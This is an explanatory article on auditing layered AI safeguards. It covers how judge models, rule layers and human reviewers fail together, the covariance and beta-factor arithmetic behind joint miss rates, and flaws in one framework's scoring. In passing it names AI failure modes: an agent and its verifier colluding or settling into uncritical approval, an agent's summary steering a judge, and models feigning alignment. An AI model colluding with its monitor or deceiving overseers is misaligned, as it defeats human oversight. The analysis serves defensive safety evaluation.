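# When formal independence audits of AI safety architectures create false assurance

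## What an independence audit is meant to establish

AI developers usually use several safeguards. A company might have one model answer users, a second model judge the answers, fixed rules block certain actions, and human reviewers check doubtful cases. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers and their connections make up the system's safety architecture. An independence audit is a structured review of that architecture in which auditors map how the layers could fail together and score the result. Full audits of this kind are still mostly proposals. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

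A small example shows what the auditors are after. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a system with two layers, and each layer misses 10% of harmful requests. The first layer lets 100 through. If the second layer's failures have nothing to do with the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, and 10 requests get past both. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through, is then 1%. If the second layer fails on exactly the requests that the first one missed, it stops none of the 100, and the joint miss rate is 10%. In symbols:

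P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Independence is the assumption that layer B's miss rate on inputs layer A misses equals its overall miss rate. Testing each layer alone cannot check this. If each layer misses 10% of inputs, both will miss the same input 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. The entanglement tax is the actual joint miss rate divided by the rate that independence would predict, so it is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. It can fall below 1 if the second layer is strong where the first is weak.

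### Why developers stack layers

Layered safeguards are attractive because, if they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail shrinks quickly with each added layer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail at once, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, the chance is 10%, which is worse than with the single technique. Safety engineers call this strategy defence in depth, and Dung and Mai cite Google DeepMind and OpenAI as adopting it. Few of its advocates quantify the benefit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "nobody says what a layer is worth", even though everyone recommends using them.

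Dung and Mai then ask which alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) would fail under the same conditions. They take seven techniques and seven failure modes, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, AI systems that collude, or a sudden jump in capability. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly.
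- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback hands the rating to a model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's judgments.

The AI-feedback and weak-to-strong methods come out as vulnerable to the same six of the seven failure modes. Human feedback is vulnerable to all of those six except collusion, because no second AI takes part in the rating. Combining all three methods would therefore give a developer very little extra protection. Representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts in a model's internal activity, is vulnerable to only two of the seven failure modes, but human feedback is vulnerable to both of them too.

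These are reasoned judgments about what might happen, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Some of the entries are doubtful even by the paper's own account. For example, its table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The seven techniques are ways of training or designing a model, and Dung and Mai deliberately set monitoring aside. Their analysis therefore gives a reason to look for shared failures among deployed layers, but it doesn't estimate how common these are.

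Dung and Mai argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves priority over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. In the two-layer example, replacing the fully overlapping second layer with a less reliable one that misses 30% of cases, independently of the first layer, would cut the joint miss rate from 10% to 3%.

### Three meanings of independence

People who discuss AI audits use "independence" to mean three different things, and a company can have any one of them without the others.

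Auditor independence is about who carries out the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors who hold no direct financial stake in the company, audit firms that do not depend on one client for a material share of their revenue, and fees that do not depend on the findings. It adds that this may not be enough, since an auditor can still suspect that future work depends on a favourable result. Current practice falls short of these conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) points out that the outsiders with the fewest ties to a company often lack the access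 they need to verify its claims. This matters for an independence audit because finding out whether two safeguards share training data may require records that an outsider cannot get.

Organisational independence means that the people who check a system are separate from those who build it. The usual reference is IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software. Its conditions are technical independence (the checkers did not develop the product), managerial independence (they answer to someone else) and financial independence (the developers do not control their budget). Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt these conditions to AI agents that write software. In their version, the verifying agent should not see the builder's conversation or reasoning, the builder's process should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier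 should gain nothing from the builder's success.

Statistical independence is a property of the failures themselves, and means that one layer's failure on a case makes another layer's failure no more likely. Of the three kinds of independence, only this one justifies the multiplication in the two-layer example. The other two matter because people treat them as evidence of statistical independence or as ways to achieve it.

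### Why separate organisations can share blind spots

How good a sign is organisational independence? Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that it has stopped being one wherever both parties use related AI models. His argument starts from a model of coincident failure that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Let b be the probability that a builder introduces a flaw on a given task, and t the probability that a verifier misses that flaw. Both vary from task to task. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets past the pair is

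P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E stands for the average and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. Verification standards implicitly assume that the covariance is zero.

Finding the same tasks difficult is enough to make a builder's and a verifier's failures positively correlated, even if the two have not communicated and share no staff. Suppose one task in five is hard, that on hard tasks the builder introduces a flaw half the time and the verifier misses half the flaws, and that neither ever errs on the easy ones. Each then has an average failure rate of 10%, and multiplying the two rates predicts that 1% of tasks end in an undetected flaw. The true figure is a quarter of the hard tasks, or 5% of all tasks.

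Besides shared difficulty, a builder and a verifier can make the same errors because their models are related. Ghanem uses the term "shared generative substrate" for the training data, model family, training procedure, vendor and tools that shape a model's errors. A model tends to treat the flawed patterns it writes as normal, so a related model tends to let them pass. Two firms can have separate staff, managers and budgets, satisfy IEEE 1012 in full, and still license the same model or fine-tune from the same base. Buying from a different vendor removes only part of the overlap, because vendors train on much the same public text and code. Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a particular pair of builder and verifier and can only be established by measuring that pair, since the same verifier may be independent of one builder and correlated with another.

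Separate human teams never guaranteed statistical independence, so the claim that organisational independence "no longer" implies it slightly overstates how reliable that inference was in the past. Ghanem himself cites the experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. When teams share models, more of the correlation can be missing from an organisation chart.

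Ghanem argues that human reviewers can provide an independent check even though they share textbooks and habits, because they need to be independent only of the machine whose work they check, not of one another, and people learn by a different process from different material. He grants that a reviewer can easily lose this independence by seeing the machine's verdict before forming a view. Conventional software tools, such as analysers that apply fixed rules, share none of a language model's habits, but they detect only the kinds of flaw they were written to find and cannot check whether the specification was right.

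Ghanem reports no new experiment and labels his central claim a hypothesis. He proposes that models which build, defend and test software fail together when they share a substrate. The nearest direct evidence on vendors tentatively supports him. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small software services and compared the builder's own tests with those of separate verifiers. A verifier that started with a fresh context found significantly more of the faults than the builder's tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). Switching to a model from another provider did not improve detection further, though with so few faults the study could have missed a modest benefit. Detection improved when the verifier did not share the builder's context, whereas a change of vendor, which is far easier for an auditor to record, had no measurable benefit. Earlier measurements cited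 in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) also showed that when models from different vendors both err, they agree in a majority of cases.

### Three forms of entanglement

Layers can become dependent in ways other than sharing a model. Entanglement is the broader term for anything that makes layers fail together, including one layer's influence on another. This use of the word and the idea of auditing for entanglement come from the Delegation Risk Framework, an undated website that proposes methods for limiting the harm AI systems can do when people delegate work to them. According to its *About This Site* page, Ozzie Gooen wrote most of it over a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude. The page describes the contents as exploratory, the formulas and numbers as illustrative, and the recommendations as untested in production. No organisation is known to have adopted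 the framework, and its *FAQ & Common Objections* page acknowledges that there is no proof it works for AI systems. The framework's vocabulary is more useful than its figures, because its warning that real protection is often 10 to 100 times worse than assuming independent layers would predict is an illustration with no data behind it.

To explain that vocabulary, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements* describes a government office in which a clerk prepares cases and a reviewer approves them.

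Passive entanglement arises when two auditors trained at the same institution and work from the same manual. Neither learned to recognise a certain type of fraud, so both miss it, even though neither influences the other. Two AI checkers built on the same provider's model are in the same position.

Active entanglement occurs through the case summary. The reviewer reads what the clerk wrote, so the clerk's sense of what is important shapes what the reviewer notices, even though no one intends harm. Likewise, a judge model that reads an agent's account of its actions instead of the raw record misses whatever the agent left out.

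Adversarial entanglement is coordination against the people the check is supposed to protect. In an office, a clerk learns over the years how to word cases for approval, and the reviewer learns to trust the clerk and approves the cases without scrutiny. Similarly, an AI agent and its verifier can settle into a pattern of approval, with or without hidden signals between them.

The line between the last two forms is blurry. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Types of Entanglement* uses almost the same story of a clerk and reviewer growing used to each other to illustrate a feedback loop, which it classes as active entanglement. An auditor would have to decide which form a case like this takes, because the site recommends rotating the pair for a feedback loop but monitoring and penalties for explicit collusion.

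The distinction helps show what an audit could overlook. Running two checkers on the same set of harmful cases can detect passive entanglement, but it reveals nothing about a summary that reaches the reviewer only in live operation. The site also cautions that an audit should look for cases that several layers miss, since agreement on the threats they catch is harmless, and that checking layers two at a time can miss failures that appear only when three or more interact. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglement Audit Guide* allows one day for a quick assessment and five or more for a deep one.

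### What counts as false assurance

An audit creates false assurance when it makes people more confident in a system than the audit's evidence supports. This can happen even when the system is safe, if people lack good grounds for trusting it as much as they do. A careless audit creates no false assurance if nobody believes it.

An accurate audit can therefore mislead. This has happened outside AI safety, with forensic DNA software. US laboratories must test such software before using it in criminal cases, and a standard called ASB 018 sets out what the tests should cover. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five public reports of these tests and judged that all five could count as compliant. But the reports fell short of the standard's purpose, because its drafters wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever testing exposed failures,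 and none of the reports set such limits. A laboratory could thus defensibly say that it had complied with ASB 018, and a judge could easily take this to mean that the software was reliable. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

Readers can also apply a finding beyond its scope. Kalkar and colleagues hold that an evaluation should apply only to the version, uses, users and operating conditions specified in its record, and should not carry over automatically to another deployment. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a component in isolation and takes the result as a verdict on the whole system. They also think an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

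Independence audits can also be misread because "independence" has several meanings. Suppose a report accurately states that an outside firm with no financial ties to the developer has confirmed that the judge model comes from a different vendor. This establishes auditor independence and a degree of organisational independence. A reader who then multiplies the two miss rates is assuming statistical independence, for which the report gives no evidence.

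Sion and April try to guard against such leaps through the format of their proposed assurance report. For each requirement, the report lists what the verifier established and what remains unverified. A person makes the release decision and must weigh the list partly by tacit judgment, the practical knowledge that experts cannot fully write down as rules. Sion and April chose to omit an overall trust score because they see no empirical basis, at present, for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number.

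## How an architecture becomes an independence score

Sion and April decline to reduce their evidence to one number, but the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglement Audit Guide* leads an auditor from a list of components to a headline figure and a risk grade. The guide prints its worksheets and thresholds, so a reader can check how the score is calculated. The framework's *Introduction* cautions that the framework is no "substitute for careful judgment".

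### From inventory to executive summary

The auditor first agrees the scope with the organisation, including the entanglement tax it will accept, which is under 10 for a low-stakes system, under 5 for medium stakes and under 2 for high stakes. The auditor then makes an inventory of every agent, verifier, monitor and human process, recording its vendor, type of technology, inputs from other components, outputs and shared resources. The guide's sample diagram has an agent and a monitor that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4, a verifier that runs on Anthropic's Claude, a second verifier that applies fixed rules, and a human reviewer. The agent, the monitor and the Claude verifier also share a database, which a list of vendors would not show.

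The auditor then looks for passive entanglement. Vendor concentration comes from the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

HHI = (share of vendor 1)² + (share of vendor 2)² + …

A vendor's share here is its fraction of the components, so a system with a single vendor scores 1. The auditor also scores diversity from 0, when every component uses the same approach, to 4, when the components use several fundamentally different approaches. Two more worksheets cover shared infrastructure and training data overlap, for which the auditor may answer "unknown".

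To assess active entanglement, the auditor rates how strongly each component's output could sway the next one's decision, and runs a framing test on each agent-verifier pair. The test uses 20 cases with known correct answers. The verifier judges them once without the agent's output, once with that output framed positively, and once with it framed negatively. The gap in accuracy between the positive and negative runs is the "frame sensitivity". A further phase uses attack tests and checklists to look for adversarial entanglement.

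Finally, the auditor fills in a matrix with one correlation for each pair of layers, derives a joint miss rate from it, and calculates the entanglement tax. The grade is "low" for a tax under 3 with few other high-risk findings, "moderate" for a tax from 3 to 10, "high" from 10 to 50, and "critical" above 50.

These inputs differ greatly in how much evidence they contain:

| Input | How the auditor obtains it | Kind of evidence |
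|---|---|---|
| Vendor concentration | Counts components per vendor | Measured |
| Diversity points | Picks a level from 0 to 4 | Judged |
| Training-data overlap | Compares known sources, or ticks "unknown" | Judged |
| Influence between layers | Rates each connection from none to strong | Judged |
| Frame sensitivity | Runs 20 cases under different framings | Measured |
| Each layer's miss rate | Fills in a blank, with no step that measures it for every layer | Unspecified |
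| Correlation between layers | Takes a range by vendor and technology, and may adjust it after testing | Mostly looked up |
| Entanglement tax | Calculates it from the miss rates and correlations | No better than its inputs |
| Risk grade | Compares the tax with thresholds and weighs the other findings | Partly judged |

The correlations matter most because the tax depends on them directly. The guide suggests 0.7 to 0.9 for two layers from the same provider, 0.4 to 0.6 for the same technology from different providers, and 0.1 to 0.3 for different technologies. If an auditor uses these ranges unchanged, the tax adds no new information, because it is determined by the vendors and technologies in the inventory and the assumed miss rates. Two companies with the same mix of vendors would get the same tax even if one had written separate instructions for each model and the other had copied one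 prompt into all of them.

Recording more about each model would not establish independence either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point out that differences in provider, architecture and size do not ensure independent behaviour.

The executive summary hides these differences. Its template shows the tax, the concentration index and two counts from the adversarial phase, then states how many times worse the system's "actual protection" is than independence would imply. It has no field for the number of cases tested or the source of the correlations. The detailed report has a place for raw data and calculations, but a manager who reads only the summary cannot tell a tax measured on 10,000 cases from one the auditor looked up.

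### What the thresholds can detect

Three vendors with equal shares have a concentration index of 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, which the guide classes as high because it is above 0.25. With n equal vendors the index is 1/n, and unequal shares raise it, so a low score (under 0.15) requires at least seven vendors. The guide's sample system scores 0.36 if the rules and the human reviewer both count as in-house.

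The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantitative Metrics* contains a different diversity scale, with up to two points each for provider, architecture, training data, methodology and timing. Three vendors get full marks for provider diversity, although the same three count as a problem on the concentration index. A code-review system with GPT-4, Claude and a static analyser (a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it) would get two points for its three providers and one each for architecture, overlapping training data and methodology. If all three checks run at the same stage, it gets none for timing. The total of 5 just meets the site's benchmark for a healthy system. If an auditor judged the two models' training data to be the same rather than overlapping, the total would be 4 and the system would fall short. Neither scale counts failures, and a developer could improve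 on both without removing any of the failures that the checks share.

The framing test does observe behaviour, but 20 cases are too few for its thresholds. Each case counts for 5 percentage points, and "low" sensitivity means a gap under 5 points, so the verifier must get the same number right in the positive and negative runs. A difference of one case counts as moderate and a difference of four as high. A verifier that ignored the framing but had a 10% chance of error on each case would still get different totals in the two runs about four times in five.

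The formula can also miss complete dependence. Suppose 10 of the 20 cases are sound and 10 are faulty, and the verifier always follows the agent's framing. Under positive framing it approves everything and gets the 10 sound cases right. Under negative framing it rejects everything and gets the 10 faulty cases right. Accuracy is 50% both times, so the gap is zero and the guide's rating is "low contamination risk". The Delegation Risk Framework's metrics page instead compares a neutral framing with a suggestive one, which would expose this verifier. Counting the cases in which the decision changed would also expose it.

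Finding no changed decisions in 20 cases would still leave considerable doubt about the framing's effect. If the framing truly changed 14% of decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 20 cases would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. That result therefore rules out only rates above roughly 14%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Modeling Approaches* advises readers to distrust measurements from fewer than 1,000 test cases, which is 50 times the number in the framing test.

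Even a thousand cases would give only a rough estimate of the tax for three layers that each miss 10%. Independence predicts one joint miss per thousand cases. If nine cases got past all three layers, the exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate would run from about 0.4% to 1.7%, so the tax could be anywhere from 4 to 17. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports such intervals for the joint misses it measured and gives only a bound where no case got past every layer.

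### From pairwise correlations to a joint miss rate

Most of the arithmetic is in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Correlation Calculator*, a set of look-up tables for layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases. For two layers, its figures follow from the standard definition of correlation. Let each layer miss a share p of cases, and score a layer 1 on a case if it misses and 0 if it doesn't. The score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of two layers' scores is the rate at which both miss minus p², the rate that independence predicts. The correlation, written ρ (rho), is the covariance divided by the variance:

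ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ. The joint miss rate rises linearly from 1% at ρ = 0 to 10% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 it is 5.5%, so the second layer misses 55% of the cases the first layer missed.

When two layers have different miss rates, the last term becomes ρ multiplied by the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂), and the difference limits how large ρ can be. If a model misses 10% of cases and a human reviewer misses 1%, they can both miss the same case at most 1% of the time, which caps ρ at about 0.30. The site suggests a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for a neural network and a human expert, so an auditor who chose a value near the top of that range would enter a correlation that these two layers could not have.

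The calculator's main worked example is a code-review system with GPT-4, Claude and a static analyser, each with a 10% miss rate. The site assigns a correlation of 0.5 between the two models and 0.2 between each model and the analyser. The average across the three pairs is 0.3, for which the site's three-layer table gives a joint miss rate of 0.86%. If the layers were independent, the rate would be 0.1%, so the tax is 8.6, which the site rounds to 9.

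The three correlations do not determine that answer. By the two-layer formula, GPT-4 and Claude both miss 5.5% of cases, and each model shares 2.8% with the analyser. How many cases get past all three depends on whether the shared misses are the same cases. Both of these distributions of 1,000 harmful cases have exactly the required miss rates and correlations:

| Layers that miss the case | Fewest joint misses | Most joint misses |
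|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-4 and Claude only | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-4 and analyser only | 28 | 0 |
| Claude and analyser only | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4 only | 17 | 45 |
| Claude only | 17 | 45 |
| Analyser only | 44 | 72 |
| None | 811 | 783 |

The joint miss rate for all three layers can be anything from 0 to 2.8%, the rate at which the analyser and either model miss the same case. The tax can therefore be anything from 0 to 28, and the grade can be low, moderate or high. The 0.86% figure comes from an additional assumption about how the three layers fail together, which the site does not state. More precise pairwise correlations would not determine the joint miss rate. The auditor has to run all three layers on the same cases and count the ones they all miss, as the Delegation Risk Framework's modelling page recommends.

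### Tables that contradict each other

The calculator's two-layer and three-layer tables cannot both be right if ρ means the same thing in each. At ρ = 0.7, the two-layer table lists a joint miss rate of 7.3%. If every pair of layers in a three-layer system has that correlation, then out of 1,000 cases the first layer misses 100, the second misses 73 of those 100, and the third misses 73 of the same 100. Those two sets of 73 total 146, so they must overlap in at least 46 cases, which get past all three layers. The joint miss rate is therefore at least 4.6%, but the three-layer table lists 3.03%.

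The site never defines ρ for three layers, so the table might use a different measure of dependence. That would remove the contradiction but undermine the worked example, because the auditor would be entering pairwise correlations into a table meant for another measure. The code on the Delegation Risk Framework's modelling page defines "correlation" in yet another way, as the number of cases both layers miss divided by the number that at least one misses. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of cases would score about 0.05 by this measure, not 0.

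The definitions differ enough to give very different results for three layers that each stop 90% of harmful cases and are "50% correlated". The calculator gives a joint miss rate of 1.78%, while the Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Definitions* gives about 5%. The framework's *Solutions & Mitigations* gives about 85% protection, or a 15% miss rate. That figure is impossible, since any one of the layers would stop 90% by itself. It also doesn't follow from the page's own method, which counts the three layers as 1.5 effective layers and would imply about 97% protection.

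An auditor could therefore report a tax of 18, 50 or 150 for the same system, depending on which page of the site they used. The modelling page also contradicts its own planning formula. For a target of 99.9% protection, using layers that are each 90% effective and have a correlation of 0.5, it lists seven layers as enough, but the formula gives 12.

### Why hard cases produce shared failures

The covariance formula that Ghanem applies to builders and verifiers goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which models programs that separate teams write to one specification. The same derivation works for safeguards. Let a(x) be the chance that layer A misses case x, and b(x) the chance that layer B misses it. Suppose that neither layer influences the other, so on any given case both miss with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over all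 the cases that arrive gives

P(both miss) = E[a × b]

The covariance of a and b is, by definition, E[a × b] − E[a] × E[b]. Substituting gives

P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive whenever the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a safeguard for Indian users in which neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can parse a Telugu request transliterated into another script. Both classifiers might be nearly perfect in English, and their English miss rates would not reveal this weakness.

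Eckhardt and Lee studied versions drawn at random from one population of programmers, so the two functions are the same and the covariance becomes a variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence. The results are correlated only because the same condition applies to both coins. Low error rates are therefore no evidence of independence, because the correlation depends on how much the chance of error varies between inputs.

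Variation in difficulty across inputs can greatly increase the number of programs needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on one input in 5,000, and a majority vote among several programs must fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they were independent, but with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes 17. These numbers are hypothetical because they had no data on how difficulty varies in practice. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient, which the audit guide uses, could capture a pattern that changes from input to input.

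Under their model, the three-layer table has a further problem. A case that has got past two layers is, on average, at least as hard as one that has got past only one, so the third layer should miss it at least as often. At ρ = 0.3, the second layer misses 37% of the cases that the first missed. The third should then miss at least 37% of the 3.7% that got past both, which makes the joint miss rate at least 1.37%, but the table lists 0.86%. Every row between full independence and identical layers is below its corresponding minimum. If the same cases are hard for every layer and nothing else links the layers, the site's figures make a three-layer system look safer than it is.

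The derivation assumes that neither layer influences the other on a given case. Active entanglement, where one layer does influence the other, adds a term to the joint miss rate that the covariance does not capture.

The covariance also changes with the cases that arrive. The Delegation Risk Framework's definitions page describes layers that fail independently in normal operation but together under stress, for example when both take shortcuts under heavy load. Maintenance can also change the covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual program versions more reliable but possibly less diverse. Developers who tune every safeguard on the same failed cases could face the same trade-off.

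### A higher tax can mean a safer system

Even if an auditor could obtain the exact tax, it would not show how many harmful cases get through, because it is a ratio. In the Delegation Risk Framework's tables, five layers with a correlation of 0.3 have a tax of 93, which the guide grades as critical, and they miss 0.093% of harmful cases. Two identical layers have a better grade, with a tax of 10, on the line between moderate and high, but they miss 10% of harmful cases, more than a hundred times as many.

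Making layers more accurate can raise the tax. If the developer improves the two identical layers until each misses 1%, the joint miss rate falls from 10% to 1% but the tax rises from 10 to 100. The guide also converts the joint miss rate into "effective layers", the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* uses a similar measure and cautions that it does not reward accuracy.

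The tax also depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose two layers each independently miss half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. If one case in a hundred is hard, 0.25% of all cases get past both layers and the tax is 100. If the auditor tests the same layers on a set in which half the cases are hard, 12.5% get past both and the tax is 2. A tax measured on a red team's collection of difficult cases may therefore look reassuringly low, and it cannot be applied to ordinary traffic.

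The number also depends on how the system combines its layers. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Worked Examples* returns to GPT-4, Claude and a static analyser, this time with miss rates of 30%, 30% and 20%. It estimates that 25% of flaws get past both models and 5% get past all three checks, which gives a tax of 2.8. But the diagram has a step marked "2/3 pass", which suggests that code goes through when two of the three checks approve it. If so, at least 25% of flaws would get through, because each needs to get past only two checks. The joint miss rate is the system's miss rate only if a single objection is enough to stop an action.

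### Scoring by the weakest link

Could a different scoring rule avoid some of these problems? Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose one for audits of AI agents. It grades three things from 0 to 3:

- who controls the auditor
- how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit
- whether anyone could have altered the evidence

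The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An independent firm with tamper-proof records still scores 0 if its auditing model shares everything with the model it checks. On a points scale, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander also hold that "unknown is not independent". The Delegation Risk Framework's guide lets the auditor tick "unknown" for training-data overlap but still includes a blank for a correlation.

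To connect shared components with shared failures, they borrow the beta factor from reliability engineering, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Let γ be the chance that something the reviewers share makes them all miss a case, and q the chance that each one misses it for reasons of its own. With n reviewers,

P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ) × qⁿ

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the joint miss rate never falls below γ. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of cases and half of those misses have a common cause. Then γ is 5%, q is about 5.3%, and all three layers miss the same 5.01% of cases. With a hundred such layers, the joint miss rate would still be 5%. If "50% correlated" means that half the misses have a common cause, the figure of about 5% on the Delegation Risk Framework's definitions page is reasonable, and the 1.78% in its calculator measures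 something else.

This model makes its assumptions explicit, but the values must come from elsewhere. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure depends on two values they chose themselves, one of them a common-cause share of 90% for an auditor from the same model family. They also acknowledge that the model sets the correlation to zero when reviewers share no components, although such reviewers still tend to miss the same hard cases.

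### What a rough score is good for

The best argument for scoring is that filling in the worksheets uncovers dependencies nobody had listed. In the Delegation Risk Framework's hypothetical code-review example, the system looks diverse at first because it combines a rule-based tool with models from two vendors. The audit then finds that both models use the same prompt template, that one person wrote all the prompts and another reviews every escalation, and that all three checks run in one pipeline where a timeout can count as a pass. None of this appears in the architecture diagram, and a reviewer who examined each check alone could easily approve all three.

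A rough tax is also better than none if the alternative is to multiply the miss rates. The sample code in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does this, although a comment marks the independence assumption and the surrounding text explains why it fails. Failures in real systems can be far from independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 coincident failures among programs written by AI agents, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

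In the three-tool example, a developer who assumes independence plans for a joint miss rate of 0.1%. If the true rate is 2.8%, it is 28 times the developer's figure and about 3 times the site's estimate of 0.86%. If the true rate is only 0.2%, the site's estimate is about 4 times too high, and a developer who relies on it adds some unnecessary protection. For a system that guards against serious harm, too much protection is usually a less serious mistake than too little.

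Rough scoring also has a precedent, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note that safety engineers already estimate beta factors with structured checklists. Many of the repairs don't depend on the score's accuracy. The code-review example rates separate prompt templates for the two models as a low-cost, high-priority fix, and a developer can make that change without knowing whether the tax is 3 or 30.

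## What measurements of AI safeguards can and cannot show

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers place checks between the action it proposes and the execution. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang ran five such checks on the same 1,119 proposed actions and counted the misses they shared, instead of looking up a correlation. The correct verdict for each action was known: 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserved only a warning.

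Four of the layers were judge models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The fifth was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that flag dangerous commands. Yang then counted how many of the 560 harmful actions got past both layers of a pair:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Entanglement tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) | 4.7 |
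| Rule layer and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) | 0.9 |

The rule layer is less accurate than either judge, yet pairing a judge with it works much better than pairing the two judges. The comparison is weakened because Yang also developed the rule layer, all 1,119 actions come from the same project, and some of them were used to tune the rules. The actions were also fixed in advance, with no attacker adapting to the layers, so the results don't show how the layers would perform in the worst case.

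### Converting joint misses into layers

Yang summarises each combination as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which resembles the "effective layers" in the Delegation Risk Framework's guide. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate if each had the combination's average miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges, g is 10.5%, so n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1, slightly more than two because they shared slightly fewer misses than expected if they were independent.

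Layers that overlap completely can still score above 1. The joint miss rate then equals the miss rate of the more accurate layer, which gives the lowest possible score, or floor:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

If the miss rates are equal, the lowest possible score is 1. Suppose instead that one layer misses 1% of cases and the other misses 50%, including everything the first misses. The second layer adds no protection, but g is about 7.1% and the score is 1.74, which a reader could easily mistake for almost two layers of protection.

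Yang's data contain a milder version of this. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions, yet it scored 1.91 to 1.97 when paired with the judges. The floors for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88, so we can infer little about independence from the scores. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every score and also rescales the scores so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. If sending an action to a human counts as a miss, pairs of judges scored 0.08 to 0.33 on this scale, and the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10. With misses counted the same way, all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers, fewer than the rule layer paired with any single judge.

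### Different mechanisms overlap less than different vendors

Changing the vendor did little to reduce the overlap between judges. Yang ran another judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions, and it overlapped with the other judges about as much as the three Anthropic judges did with one another. The OpenAI and DeepSeek judges together were equivalent to 1.26 layers, while the DeepSeek judge and the rule layer were equivalent to 1.83.

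Models from different vendors also make similar errors on exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the analysis controlled for shared developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An auditor who judged diversity by vendor would have counted these two models as diverse.

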